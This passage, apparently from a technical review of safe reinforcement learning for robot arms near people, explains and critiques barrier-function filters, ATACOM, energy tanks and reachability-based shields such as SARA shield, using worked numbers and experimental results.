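A violation here means pressing on a simulated palm with more than 50 newtons, which Mulkana and colleagues treat as the threshold for discomfort. It does not mean an injury, and the international specification allows 140 newtons for sustained pressure on a hand. The simulated hand was a flat 0.5-kilogram plate, so the test did not cover fingers that the gripper could pinch.

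The reported violation rates do not match the counts over the stated 1,000 episodes. One violation would be 0.1%, not 0.2%, and CPO's seven would be 0.7%, not 2.41%. Even with only one violation in 1,000 episodes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 200. The figures also describe policies after training, and Mulkana and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred while the arm was learning. When they added random variation to the trained policy's actions, they found that the policy alone could not guarantee safety.

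In a later test with a real arm, 12 people held out five different objects in two positions. In 360 handovers, the force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons. This is encouraging, but a *safety filter*, a component between the policy and the motors that changes dangerous commands, also limited the arm's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. The tests therefore show that the combination works, but not that the learned policy would have been safe without the filter.

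The filter's limit also depends on an assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms, which gives a top speed of about 0.8 metres per second. If the arm's reflected mass were 2 kilograms, the energy at that speed would be about 0.65 joules, above the 0.49-joule limit that Thumm and colleagues used for blunt contact with a hand. During the handovers, some participants adjusted their hands to help the robot complete the pickup. In a separate test of 30 reaches, only half ended within a centimetre of the target.

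### Learned caution beneath a hard limit

Constrained learning alone does not protect nearby people well enough. *VLSA* (2025) makes the general objection that such training treats safety as a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce a boundary while the robot is running.

But a hard safety layer works better with a policy that has learned to avoid unsafe actions and so seldom needs correction. The layer can slow or stop the arm when the worker reaches across the bench, but it may not be able to find a better route to the tray. If the policy keeps heading for the worker, the arm will spend much of its time stopping and starting. Mulkana and colleagues note that replacing a policy's actions can also make the motion jerky, which is a particular problem during a handover.

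*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that practical deployments combine learned policies with fixed speed limits, force limits and keep-out zones.

The combination also makes a risk budget much easier to defend. If a hard layer already prevents dangerous contact, engineers can count interventions by that layer, rather than collisions, as the cost. The arm can then learn from its mistakes without hitting anyone. With a limit of 0.01 per episode, 6,000 episodes would allow 60 interventions, whereas the same limit on collisions would allow the arm to hit the worker 60 times.

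## Correcting each action before the robot executes it

The safety filter in the ContactRL handovers changed dangerous commands to keep the arm within a fixed energy limit. Other filters adjust the limit based on the distance between the arm and the worker, so the arm can move fast when the worker is far away.

### Control barrier functions

Many filters rely on a *control barrier function*, a formula h(x) that measures how much safety margin remains in state x. The state is safe if h(x) ≥ 0. If the robot has to stay at least 0.3 metres from a person, and d is the distance between them, the simplest choice is

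h = d − 0.3

When the policy proposes an action u_p, the filter computes the closest action u that does not use up the margin too quickly:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The engineers choose α, which sets how fast the margin may shrink. The robot can approach quickly while the margin is large, but has to stop approaching when the margin reaches zero. If a proposed action already meets the condition, the robot executes it unchanged.

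Suppose α is 2 per second. If the robot approaches at speed v and the person at speed w, the distance shrinks at v + w, so the filter allows

v ≤ 2(d − 0.3) − w

| Distance | Person | Margin h | Fastest approach allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | Standing still | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.4 m | Standing still | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | Standing still | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 m | Walking in at 1.6 m/s | 0.1 m | −1.4 m/s (a retreat) |

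If the person stays still, a robot that always uses its full allowance slows down as it gets closer. Its margin after t seconds is h(0)e^(−2t), so a robot that starts 0.8 metres from the person is 0.37 metres away after one second and 0.31 after two, and it never reaches 0.3.

The last row shows how the guarantee can fail. If the robot was approaching at 0.2 metres per second when the person started walking, it has to change its velocity by 1.6 metres per second. An arm that can accelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 0.64 seconds to do this, during which the person walks about a metre. The definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) excludes this case by requiring that the robot have an available action that satisfies the condition in every state. So d − 0.3 is not a valid control barrier function for a robot that cannot retreat fast enough, even though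 a program can still compute it.

The robot's braking ability also limits how large α can be. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at α²h. At 0.8 metres, that is 2 m/s² if α is 2 but 12.5 m/s² if α is 5, which may be more than the motors can deliver.

A robot that can move sideways does not always have to stop. If it is 0.4 metres from a still person and the policy proposes moving at 0.6 metres per second towards the person and 0.5 sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. But if the tray is directly behind the worker and the policy keeps proposing a straight line, the arm stops just outside the limit and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses when filters create such resting points and when they make a robot loop endlessly.

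### A barrier function on an industrial arm

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the braking problem by basing h on the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began an emergency stop now, rather than on the current distance. A minimum distance of 0.25 metres is then subtracted. The prediction accounts for a 0.15-second reaction time, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, and the person's current speed and acceleration. The robot was a UR10e arm hanging from the ceiling. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, a radar sensor checked the person's position, and the filter ran 500 times a second.

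The team ran about four hours of simulated pick-and-place work beside a recorded person. With a standard speed and separation monitor, which could slow the arm but not move it off its path, the arm finished 41 laps. With a barrier filter that could move it off the path, the arm finished 994 laps, but it reached only 63% of its waypoints and swerved into the operator's workspace. With another version of the filter, which slowed the arm and limited how far it could stray, it finished 789 laps and reached 93% of the waypoints. An exploring arm has no fixed path to return to, so it would probably move more like the arm that swerved.

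On the real arm, h sometimes fell below zero. In some cases the arm was already backing away, but in others it was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse quickly enough. A negative h does not mean a collision, since there are 25 centimetres in reserve, but it does contradict the paper's conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance, which would reduce the extra speed.

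### Exploring along the constraints

A barrier filter corrects actions after the policy proposes them. Another approach gives the policy only safe actions to choose from. Its best-known version is ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold").

Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by ATACOM's developers, explains the idea with a sphere. A point on the sphere stays on its surface if it always moves along a tangent. ATACOM turns the safety rules into a similar surface and lets the policy choose only directions tangent to it.

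A rule such as "stay 0.3 metres away" has the form k(s) ≤ 0, where k = 0.3 − d. This describes a region, not a surface, so the program adds a *slack variable* μ ≥ 0 and writes

k(s) + μ = 0

Here μ is the remaining margin, the same quantity as h in the earlier example. All the combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form the surface. The command then has three parts:

u = −J⁺ψ − K·J⁺c + B·a

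The policy chooses a, and the columns of B are the directions along the surface. The term with ψ cancels changes that would happen anyway, such as the person walking closer. The term with c, the current error in the equation, pulls the system back with strength K if it has drifted off the surface. The matrix J⁺ converts a desired change in the constraints into a command. Near the limit, an action that would have pushed the gripper towards the worker's hand instead moves it mostly along the limit.

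Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, compared ATACOM with a barrier filter on a simulated drone. ATACOM was safer and handled disturbances better, which they attribute to the way it gradually adjusted the action as the drone neared a boundary.

The experiments closest to shared work used TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), the robot learned in simulation to reach into a shelf, to drive among other robots that did not avoid it, and to hold a cup upright while keeping clear of a person. The constraints came from a neural network that estimated the distance to complicated shapes, including a human body. The robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials with a real person and never hit the person. These trials tested a trained policy, so the robot did not explore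 near the person. With only 25 trials, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

Liu and colleagues trained a KUKA arm to play air hockey in simulation, then let it explore on a real table. It scored on 87% of shots in simulation, but at first on only 12% on the real table. After 3,000 practice episodes over about 24 hours, with a second robot putting the puck back, its success rate rose to 71%. Constraint violations stayed close to zero in tests during this practice. This is good evidence that a real arm can learn from exploratory actions under hard constraints. But the constraints covered only the table and the arm's own joints, which are much easier to predict than a person. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newer extension of ATACOM, reports tests with air hockey and a drone, but only in simulation.

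Moving obstacles are harder to avoid than fixed ones. Liu and colleagues simulated a small robot that had to cross a space with ten obstacles moving in circles, and ran 1,000 episodes for each condition. The table shows how often the robot reached its target in time without a collision when given different information about the obstacles' velocity.

| Obstacles' top speed, compared with the robot's | Exact velocity | Velocity estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
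|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to the workbench because a worker's hand can easily move faster than an arm keeping to a safe speed. Even with perfect information, the robot failed in 13% of episodes. It could not always outrun an obstacle, and sometimes no available action satisfied every constraint. Robohub compares this to prey that can avoid each predator alone but not a group closing in from all sides. ATACOM checks one step at a time and does not plan ahead to avoid such traps.

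Engineers also have to specify the right constraint. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested ATACOM on simulated air hockey with a constraint that did not ensure the robot could stay safe from one moment to the next. ATACOM was then about as unsafe as ordinary Soft Actor-Critic. A version that learned its constraint from experience was safer than the other learning methods, but it trained more slowly and had to break the constraint early in training to learn where the limit was.

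### Limiting energy instead of distance

For tasks that require contact, such as a handover, an *energy tank* limits how much energy the controller can put into the arm's motion. The tank is a number in the control software. The program subtracts from it the energy the motors deliver when they speed the arm up, and adds back the energy they remove when they slow it down.

At each step of length Δt, the policy requests a force that would deliver power P. The program multiplies the force by the largest factor s, up to 1, for which

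s·P·Δt ≤ T − T_min

If the tank has reached its minimum, T_min, a force that would speed the arm up shrinks to zero. Energy only moves between the tank and the arm, so the arm's kinetic energy H can never exceed

H(0) + T(0) − T_min

The engineers set the starting level T(0) so that this total equals the energy limit for the nearest body part. The cap does not depend on what the policy requests.

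At 0.4 metres per second, an arm with the 4.26-kilogram reflected mass from the earlier examples carries 0.34 joules. With a limit of 0.49 joules for a hand, that leaves 0.15 joules in the tank. If the policy then outputs a 50-newton push, the tank runs out after about 7 milliseconds, when the arm reaches 0.48 metres per second, and the push ends.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, extended this to contact. If the worker shoves the arm forwards, the program deducts the added energy from the tank, and brakes the arm if the tank is already at its minimum. The method uses only forces and speeds, so engineers do not have to know the arm's mass accurately. In a simulation, a KUKA arm worked first near a person's chest, with an energy limit of 1.6 joules, and then near the shoulders, with a limit of 2.5 joules.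 It often moved faster than the specification's speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 metres per second while staying within the energy limits. Late in the run it had to move slower than the speed limit, because other parts of the arm were also moving and the total energy had reached its limit.

The simulation raised the energy limit, which is easier to handle than lowering it. If an arm is carrying 2.5 joules when the chest becomes the nearest body part, it is 0.9 joules over the chest's limit of 1.6 joules and needs time to brake. Benzi and colleagues left a proof of safety during such changes for future work.

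A cap on kinetic energy also does not limit how hard a slow arm can squeeze. When the arm presses into a hand, the energy that the hand absorbs goes back into the tank under these equations, so the arm can keep pressing. A robot that might trap a hand therefore needs a separate force limit.

The tank can also empty very quickly. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) therefore limited how fast energy could leave it, as well as the total. They trained policies to get through a maze by touch, then ran them on a real Franka arm. Policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine runs. The policy trained without them failed in one of three runs because it pressed too hard at a turn.

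### What the policy learns when a filter changes its actions

At 0.4 metres from a still person, the filter in the first example reduces proposed speeds of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 metres per second to 0.2 metres per second. The arm moves identically each time and earns the same reward, so the learner has no evidence that any proposal is better than the others. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) explains that this ambiguity weakens the critic's estimates, and that replacing the proposal entirely gives the policy little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

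The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the action that the robot executed, since that action produced the result. Otherwise, when the filter reduces a proposed speed of 1.0 metre per second to 0.2, the critic would attribute the safe outcome to the faster speed. Training on the executed action prevents this error, but the policy may still come to rely on the filter. If a camera then loses sight of the worker's hand, the filter makes no correction, and the arm carries out whatever the policy proposes.

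Relying on a filter need not make the robot worse at its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a robot that learns under a perfect filter, and keeps it afterwards, can perform as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. A perfect filter blocks every action that would make a failure unavoidable and changes nothing else. They also trained a simulated car to reach a goal among pillars and to circle inside a walled square. With a filter that simulated a safe fallback before accepting each action, the car never broke the safety rule in five training runs per task, and it earned at least as much reward as cars trained without a filter.

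The proof shows that filters need not limit what a robot can learn. It is less useful for a robot working beside a person, because it assumes that the environment follows the same rules throughout training, and a worker may change how they move as they get used to the arm. It also covers only the end of training, not how long learning takes. A filter with a generous margin for a person's sudden movements also blocks many harmless actions, so it is far from perfect in the proof's sense.

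Researchers disagree about when to use the filter:

- **In training and afterwards.** *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter throughout, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains through a filter and adds no safety term to the task reward.
- **In training only.** *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a filter with a safety reward while a humanoid learns to climb stairs, and then removes the filter.
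- **Afterwards only.** Zhang and colleagues switched their energy filter off during training because it would have hidden violations from the learner.

When a robot learns on hardware near a person, the only defensible option is to keep the action filter on both during and after training. Training without the filter is acceptable in simulation, where Zhang and colleagues did it, but on a real arm it would be unconstrained exploration. Removing the filter after training leaves only the caution the policy has learned. Engineers can still encourage that caution by penalising the difference between the proposed and filtered actions, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does.

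### SAGE

In *SAGE*, published in September 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues tackled this problem for teams of robots that carry a shared load. Each robot chooses its movements with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that engineers can read. A barrier filter then corrects the robots' actions together, because one robot's movement changes what is safe for the others.

During training, SAGE first passes each proposal through a softened copy of the filter. If the limit is 0.2 metres per second and the tree proposes 0.6, the exact filter removes the whole excess of 0.4. The softened version leaves a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of it. With κ at 3, that is a quarter, so the result is 0.3. A proposal of 1.0 would give 0.4, so the learner gets different results for the two proposals, whereas the exact filter would reduce both to 0.2. The program adds exploration noise to the softened action, and the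 exact filter corrects the result before the robot moves. As training proceeds, κ rises, which makes the softened filter stricter. A second mechanism adjusts the robots' separate learning updates to fit an update calculated for the whole team.

The researchers tested the method in nine simulated settings with narrow gates, corridors and a maze.

| Method | Success | Steps with a collision, per 1,000 | Dropped loads | Tree's own actions that broke a rule |
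|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% | Not measured |
| Filter only | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% | 24.2% |
| Filter and softened training | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| SAGE, with both mechanisms | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% | 14.2% |

The filter alone prevented almost all the collisions but more than doubled the number of dropped loads, probably because sudden corrections to one carrier disturb the others. Its constraints did not prevent drops, though a falling table can also injure a person. SAGE eliminated most of this increase, but its robots still dropped more loads than unfiltered ones. One in seven of the trees' own actions still broke a rule, so the policies depended less on the filter but were still not safe without it.

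Li and colleagues then had two Unitree G1 humanoids and a person carry a board together, with four trials in each of two formations. The trips took about two minutes, the board stayed nearly level, and the closest approach to an obstacle was about 9 centimetres. The trained system can therefore work with a real partner, but the trials do not show that SAGE is safer than a plain filter on hardware, because they had no comparison, and the robots did not learn during them.

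### What a filter has to know

A filter's guarantee holds only if its equations accurately describe the robot and the person. Liu and colleagues tested a wrong model in simulated air hockey by giving ATACOM false values for the arm's top speed. When the value was too high, the program commanded movements that the arm could not perform, and violations increased. With the correct value, the arm still broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and followed its commands imperfectly.

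Engineers can add a margin for such errors. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) did this for a humanoid that a person steered past a small box. With the margin, the robot avoided the box every time. In three comparison trials, its hand entered the forbidden zone each time, by up to 8 centimetres.

The person's position is harder to measure than the robot's. If the sensors at the workbench overestimate the distance to the worker's hand by 10 centimetres, the filter in the first example allows 0.4 metres per second at a true distance of 0.4 metres, twice the correct limit. It also lets the arm come within 0.2 metres of the hand instead of 0.3. Many experiments avoid this problem with equipment that a factory may not have. The TIAGo++ trials needed a motion-capture system, and the humanoid located its box by printed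 markers. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes one earlier system that got obstacle positions from a headset and another that assumed the layout of the room. If the person is moving, the filter needs their velocity as well as their position. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the general form, in which h changes with time even if the robot stands still. SAGE measures the human partner's movement and treats it as fixed while it corrects the robots, so it does not allow for the partner reacting to the correction.

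A barrier filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and sometimes the problem has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how safety rules can conflict with the limits of the motors. Rules can also conflict with one another, for example when a worker's hand approaches from one side and a wall blocks the other. When rules conflict, ATACOM produces a compromise that may break some of them, while Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as it can.

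Their solver also exceeded its 2-millisecond limit in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour, and the arm then repeated its previous command. A single repeat matters little at that rate. Braking is a greater concern because it protects the worker only if the arm can stop before reaching them. A shield based on reachability analysis checks this before the motion begins.

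## Guaranteeing a stop or a harmless contact through reachability analysis

A control barrier function limits how quickly the gap between the arm and the worker may shrink at the present moment. A shield covers a longer period by allowing the arm's next small movement only if the arm could then brake to a stop before the worker could reach it, whatever the worker did.

The check depends on *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state that a system could be in at a given time. Suppose a camera locates the worker's hand to within 2 centimetres, and the hand cannot move faster than 1.6 metres per second. After a tenth of a second, the hand must be within 18 centimetres of its measured position, whatever the worker intends to do, because the camera's error adds at most 2 centimetres and the movement at most 16.

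Programs usually cannot compute the exact reachable set of a complicated system, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the enlarged sets for the arm and the person do not overlap, the real ones cannot overlap either. However, the enlargement sometimes makes the arm brake for a hand that could never have reached it.

### How the shield checks each movement

The shield that Thumm and Althoff built in 2022 runs much faster than the policy. The policy chooses target angles for the joints about five times a second. The shield runs 250 times a second, or up to 50 times per action. Each check goes like this:

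1. The program calculates the next 4 milliseconds of motion towards the policy's target.
2. It adds a full braking manoeuvre that starts where those 4 milliseconds end. The arm brakes along the path it was already following, so it does not swerve.
3. It encloses all the space the arm will pass through before it stops, and all the space the person's body could occupy in that time.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm makes the 4-millisecond movement.
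5. If they do overlap, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The program tries again at the next step, so the arm can resume before it has fully stopped.

The program represents each link and body part as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap only if the distance between their centre lines is less than their combined radii, which is quick to calculate. A check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

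In ordinary motion, each joint of the arm could turn at up to 2 radians per second and accelerate or decelerate at up to 2 radians per second squared, with low jerk to protect the gears. Within those limits, a joint at top speed would need about 1.1 seconds to stop. The braking manoeuvre allows five times the acceleration and almost 27 times the jerk, which cuts the stopping time to about 0.23 seconds.

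Frequent checks also let the arm work closer to people. If the program checked only once per action, it would have to verify all 200 milliseconds of the action as well as the braking. A hand moving at 2 metres per second could cover 40 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, but only 8 millimetres in 4 milliseconds.

The shield applies the same check to every target the policy proposes, whether random or well practised, so it does not need to restrict the proposals to keep the person safe. The guarantee is therefore as strong in the first minute of training as in the last. Learning updates do not weaken it, although they can make earlier test results out of date.

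### Why the guarantee lasts

Each check covers well under a second, but Thumm and Althoff use induction to show that the arm stays safe indefinitely because it has a verified braking manoeuvre available at every step.

The arm starts at rest, so its first braking manoeuvre is to stay where it is. Suppose the claim is true at step k. If the next check succeeds, the arm makes the 4-millisecond movement and reaches the start of the newly verified braking manoeuvre. If the check fails, the arm follows the old manoeuvre for the next 4 milliseconds, and the rest of that manoeuvre is still safe because the earlier check covered everywhere the person could go until the arm stopped. The claim is therefore true at step k + 1 in both cases, and so at every later step.

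The proof guarantees that the arm will have stopped before anyone touches it, but not that the arm will ever finish its task, since a worker who stays in the way can keep it still indefinitely. The worker can also walk into the stationary arm, as the simulated person sometimes did in the 2022 experiments.

### How much room the arm needs to stop

At 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 0.48 metres during 0.3 seconds of delay and braking. The arm also moves during that time. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) lists the quantities that determine the protective distance. For an arm moving straight towards a person, they combine as

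S = v_h(T + v_r/a) + v_r·T + v_r²/2a + C

The person approaches at speed v_h and the arm at v_r. The arm takes T seconds to react and then decelerates at a. C is the allowance for sensing error. The first term is the distance the person covers before the arm stops, and the next two add up to the distance the arm covers.

The table assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a sensing allowance of 5 centimetres.

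| Arm's speed | Time to stop | Person moves | Arm moves | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 s | 48 cm | 20 cm | 73 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.20 s | 32 cm | 7.5 cm | 44.5 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.15 s | 24 cm | 3 cm | 32 cm |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so a faster brake or camera helps even when the arm is slow. A motionless arm also needs some clearance before it can start, because it must be able to stop again.

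### Allowing contact but limiting its energy

An arm that has to stop before every possible contact is idle much of the time when someone works close to it, and it cannot place a part in the worker's hand. SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, keeps the same cycle of planning and checking but accepts contact if the arm would be moving gently enough.

The program divides the planned movement and its braking manoeuvre into short intervals. In each interval, for every link of the arm and every part of the body, one of these conditions has to be true:

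- The link and the body part cannot meet.
- They could meet, but the link could not clamp the body part, and the arm's energy is below the limit for free contact.
- The link could clamp the body part, and the arm's energy is below the limit for clamped contact.

If any interval fails, the arm rejects the whole movement and follows the last verified braking manoeuvre. The energy limits are those given earlier, which come from pain tests on people and impact tests on pig skin.

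A link can clamp a hand against the surroundings or against another link. The program assumes that clamping is possible unless it can rule it out. For a hand near the table, it has three ways of doing this:

- The hand cannot reach the table during the interval.
- The gap between the link and the table is always wider than the hand. The program uses a hand size from the 95th percentile of the population, and someone has to tell the system if an unusually large person is working there.
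- Every point on the link is moving away from the table.

Checking only the point nearest the table would not be enough for the last condition. If a link tilts as it rises, one end can move up while the other swings down. The program therefore calculates the lowest upward speed that any point on the link could have:

v_min = n·v₁ − (l + r)·‖n × ω‖

Here n is the direction straight up from the table, v₁ is the velocity of one end of the link, l and r are the link's length and radius, and ω is its rate of rotation. The first term is the speed at which that end is rising, and the second is the most that rotation could subtract from that speed at any other point on the link.

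For example, suppose a link is 40 centimetres long with a radius of 5 centimetres, and one end is rising at 0.3 metres per second. If the link is tilting at 0.5 radians per second, v_min is 0.3 − 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.075 metres per second, so the whole link is moving away. At 1 radian per second, v_min is −0.15 metres per second, and the program must treat the link as something that could trap a hand. The full formula also allows for measurement errors and changes in speed during the interval.

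A robot can also trap two body parts at once, for example if one hand is resting on the other. The program treats body parts that might touch as one thicker part, and if it cannot rule out clamping, it applies the lowest of their energy limits.

SARA shield calculates the arm's energy from the speeds of all the joints between the base and the link that might touch the person. An earlier method used the arm's reflected mass, which depends on the direction of the collision. SARA shield does not need that direction, which nobody can know before the collision happens.

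### Tests of SARA shield

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table while the robot was stopped. The tasks were stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling two robot modules. Each person did each task for three minutes, giving 30 trials and 90 minutes of movement. They then replayed the recordings in simulation while a Schunk arm moved back and forth between two places on the table.

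They measured how far the arm got along its path as a percentage of the distance it would have covered at full speed with no protection. The last column shows whether the method is provably safe under the team's assumptions.

| Method | Progress, blunt gripper | Progress, sharp gripper | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% | No |
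| Stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by reflected mass | 83.4% | 80.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating all contact as clamping | 82.3% | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% | Yes |

Allowing contact accounts for most of SARA shield's advantage over stopping at the last moment, raising progress from 59.2% to 82.3%. Sorting contacts into clamped and free added another 10 percentage points.

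The second gain is harder to explain, because the limits for blunt contact are the same whether the body part is clamped or free, so sorting should matter little for a blunt gripper. The improvement may come from the rule that applies the lowest limit to body parts that might be trapped together. The version without sorting also made the same average progress with blunt and sharp grippers, which is odd because the limits for clamped contact are much lower for sharp shapes. The benefit of allowing contact is therefore better established than the benefit of sorting it.

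The 6.8% for a fixed stop zone is mainly due to the test setup, in which someone worked at the table throughout. A fixed zone slows work much less if people visit only occasionally. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran two learning-based arms without a fence on a motor production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes. The arms slowed when something entered an outer zone and stopped when it entered an inner one. A worker came to load or unload parts only every 12 to 15 minutes. The system made 108 motors, or one every 172 seconds including pauses, compared with 159 seconds when nothing interrupted it. This is better evidence about efficiency than about safety, because the controllers had learned from demonstrations and examples, not by exploring, and the system relied on a neural network to detect obstacles.

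None of the percentages in the table measure learning. The Schunk arm followed a fixed pick-and-place path, whereas an exploring arm would attempt more varied movements and might move toward the person more often. The recorded people also could not react to the arm, because it was not moving while they did the tasks.

The team tested SARA shield on a real Schunk arm beside a person doing the same tasks, with the energy limits set for an edge. The arm made 93.7% of the progress of a simulated arm at full speed, compared with 55.9% when it had to stop at the last moment. These figures are close to the simulated ones, so the simulated results do not seem to depend on the arm having been still during the recordings. This arm did not learn while working either.

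To test clamping, the researchers drove the arm into a device that measures force and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They converted each energy limit T into a force limit with

F = √(2KT)

where K is the stiffness of the body part. For a hand, with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the blunt limit of 0.49 joules gives 271 newtons and the edge limit of 0.02 joules gives 55. The team made five measurements for each of four gripper shapes and five body parts, and all 100 stayed within the limits. This shows that the arm slowed down enough when the program knew where the body part was. It does not test the sensing, because the researchers entered the body part's position by hand, and force alone cannot show whether a sharp edge would break the skin.

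For free contact, the arm struck pendulums weighing about 1 to 6 kilograms, and the team calculated the energy each received from how high it swung. No pendulum received more than the limit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the arm stayed within the limit. Conservation of energy implies that the pendulum cannot receive more energy than the arm had, whereas Thumm and colleagues write that the arm's energy cannot exceed the pendulum's. If some energy is lost in the impact, the arm could exceed the limit while the pendulum stays below it. At higher speeds the pendulum received much less than the limit, which the researchers suggest may be because the collisions were not fully elastic.

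### Training with simulated people

SARA shield's tests did not involve learning, but its predecessor is built into *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a set of eight simulated training tasks in which an arm works with or near a person. The tasks include lifting an object together, handing objects over in either direction, stacking and hammering. Engineers can choose from seven robot arms. This earlier shield makes 25 checks during each of the policy's actions.

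The simulated person's movements come from 8 to 15 recordings made for each task. When the person has to wait for the robot, the program plays part of the recording forwards and backwards at irregular speeds, so the person fidgets until the robot has, for example, handed over the object.

The shield stops the arm before contact in most tasks, but for handovers it slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before contact. At that speed, the last 2 centimetres take four seconds. The energy limit for blunt contact with a hand would let the Schunk arm move almost 100 times as fast.

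The researchers trained Soft Actor-Critic agents on six of the tasks, with five runs of each method. Some agents had help from a hand-written expert program. The agents learned to reach a target and to pick up and place an object. They partly learned to lift an object together with a person and to hand an object to a person, but none learned to take an object from a person or to stack blocks with a person. The researchers concluded that tasks were hardest when they required complicated handling or when the person's movements were complex. They did not train agents without the shield, so it is unclear how much the shield limited the agents' learning.

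An expert's help mattered most when rewards were rare. On the pick-and-place task, agents given extra reward for acting like the expert succeeded almost every time and did better than the expert. The method requires an expert program that can suggest an action in any situation, and many real tasks have no such program.

Agents might also learn to handle only the movements in the recordings. To test this, the team trained agents for the lifting task on seven of its nine recordings and tested them on the other two. Performance was only slightly lower. This is encouraging for new recordings of the same task, but the recordings all follow a script, and a real worker may change what they do in response to the arm.

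### Reducing the number of interventions

A shield that keeps interrupting a robot arm wastes time and wears out the arm's joints. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried to prevent these interruptions while keeping the shield on.

Their program checks a whole action before the arm begins it. It adds a full stop to the end of the action and tests whether the person could get in the way at any point. If so, it changes the action in one of two ways. *Proactive replacement* tries random alternatives until one passes. *Proactive projection* keeps the original direction but shortens the movement, ending it at the furthest point clear of everywhere the person could be. If the program cannot find a suitable action, the arm usually stays where it is.

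The shield still checks every small step, so the extra check does not have to be perfect. A mistake in the extra check causes an unnecessary stop rather than a collision.

The team trained agents to move a simulated Schunk arm to a target near a person whose movements came from recordings. When used alone, the shield intervened in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% at the start of training. Adding either replacement or projection reduced the 2.5% rate to about 0.25%, which is a drop from ten interventions to one in a full episode of 400 steps. Replacement did not reduce the agents' reward, and projection reduced it slightly.

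On simpler navigation tasks, projection worked much better than replacement, because random alternatives seldom passed the check.

The researchers also tried to teach the agents to avoid interventions. With a fixed penalty, the results depended heavily on its size. On one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid the shield above all else and perform badly.

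They then treated each intervention by the shield as a cost and trained an agent with a Lagrangian method that Stooke and colleagues had designed to reduce oscillations. On the task with a person, even after exhaustive tuning, the agent never learned to perform well while rarely triggering the shield. The researchers attributed this to the task's complexity. The same method did reduce the number of wrong buttons a robot pressed in a navigation task.

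This weakens the case for putting a risk budget on interventions instead of collisions, but one task is not enough to show that the approach can never work near people.

The team later ran the trained policies on a real Schunk arm. With either replacement or projection, the arm could move away from the person instead of repeatedly stopping. As in the 2022 experiments and the human-robot gym, all the learning took place in simulation, so none of this work demonstrates a physical arm learning beside a person under one of these shields.

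### What can break the guarantee

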